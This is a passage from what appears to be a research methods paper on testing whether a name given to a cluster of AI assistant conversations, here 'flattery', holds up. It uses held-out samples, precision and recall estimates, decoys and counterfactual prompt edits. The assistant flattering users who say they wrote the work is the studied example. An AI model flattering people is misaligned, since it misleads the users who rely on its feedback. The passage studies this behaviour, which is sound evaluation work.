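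The rule then needs conversations that played no part in forming the group or choosing its name, just as Johnson and colleagues tested descriptions of errors on other images. Suppose the company collects 10,000 new conversations and assigns each one to the nearest existing group. Raters who don't know the assignments judge 100 conversations from each of three places:

| Where the conversations are | Number | Flattery, of 100 rated | Estimated total |
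|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 200 | 75 | 150 |
| In the most similar groups | 600 | 15 | 90 |
| Everywhere else | 9,200 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 275 |

This is a simple form of importance sampling, since the raters read half of the group's conversations but only about 1% of the distant ones. The estimated recall is 75%, and the estimated precision is 150 out of 240, or 63%. But even though the raters found no flattery in 100 distant conversations, the true rate there could be as high as about 3%. That would add 275 cases and lower precision to 29%. If the raters found none in 1,000 distant conversations, precision would be at least about 56%, ignoring the uncertainty in the other two rows.

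Rater errors matter most in the bottom row. If raters wrongly see flattery in 1% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false cases, and each will count as about nine conversations in the estimate. Every "yes" from distant conversations therefore needs a second opinion.

The same 300 conversations can test rival names. If "feedback on creative writing" has higher precision and recall than the original name, it is the better name, even if most of the group's conversations contain flattery. Near misses, such as warm but accurate praise, are the best test of whether the name should be "friendly tone" instead.

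The analyst should decide in advance what precision and recall the report needs. In this example, the size of the group is a poor measure of how common flattery is, because a quarter of its members don't fit the rule and at least 90 cases of flattery are probably outside the group. The company could report the estimate from the three samples instead.

The last step is necessary only if the company wants to explain the behavior. Suppose it suspects that the assistant flatters people because they say they wrote the work. The analyst takes 100 new requests for feedback and changes "I wrote this story" to "a stranger wrote this story", without changing the story. Raters judge both answers after clues to the version, such as "your story", are removed. If 26 pairs show flattery only in the first version and six only in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst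 also tests a third version with an irrelevant change, such as a new title for the story, to see how much the answers vary anyway.

| Step | Result that counts against the name | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Three people name the group separately | The names have different meanings | 1 hour |
| The same people name five decoys | Names for the decoys match about as well | 5 hours |
| Two people apply a written rule | They still disagree often after a revision | About 2 hours per round |
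| Two raters judge 300 new conversations, including near misses | A rival name does better, or precision or recall is below the level set in advance | 10 hours, or 25 with 900 more distant conversations |
| Two raters judge answers to three versions of 100 requests | Changing the suspected cause makes no clear difference | 10 hours |

A failure at the last step counts only against the explanation. "Flattery" may still describe the conversations correctly.

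The shorter version takes about 28 hours of reading, which would cost about $420 at the roughly $15 an hour Ying and colleagues paid. But many companies can't show private conversations to crowd workers, and their own staff cost more. Preparing the samples and altered requests takes additional time. The full procedure is therefore too expensive for thousands of clusters and makes sense mainly for names that will affect a decision. A company naming many clusters at once can save time by using the same decoys for all of them.

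To adapt this test to an SAE feature, the analyst would sample texts from the feature's whole range of activity, as well as texts on which it is inactive, and would test any causal claim by altering the feature. To support a claim that the label picks out one feature, the analyst would also need to compare that feature with the ones most similar to it, as in McCann's discrimination score.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random sets as decoys, Ying and colleagues showed that close alternatives reveal weak labels, and several teams have tested descriptions on new examples. There is less evidence for giving each namer a different sample or for writing a membership rule after naming a cluster. None of these studies combined all five steps, so it is unclear whether using all five leads to better decisions than spending the same 28 hours reading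 more of the group's conversations.

An analyst who changes a name after it fails a test should test the new name on conversations that nobody has used yet. Otherwise the new name may fit the test instead of the group, as happened with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.
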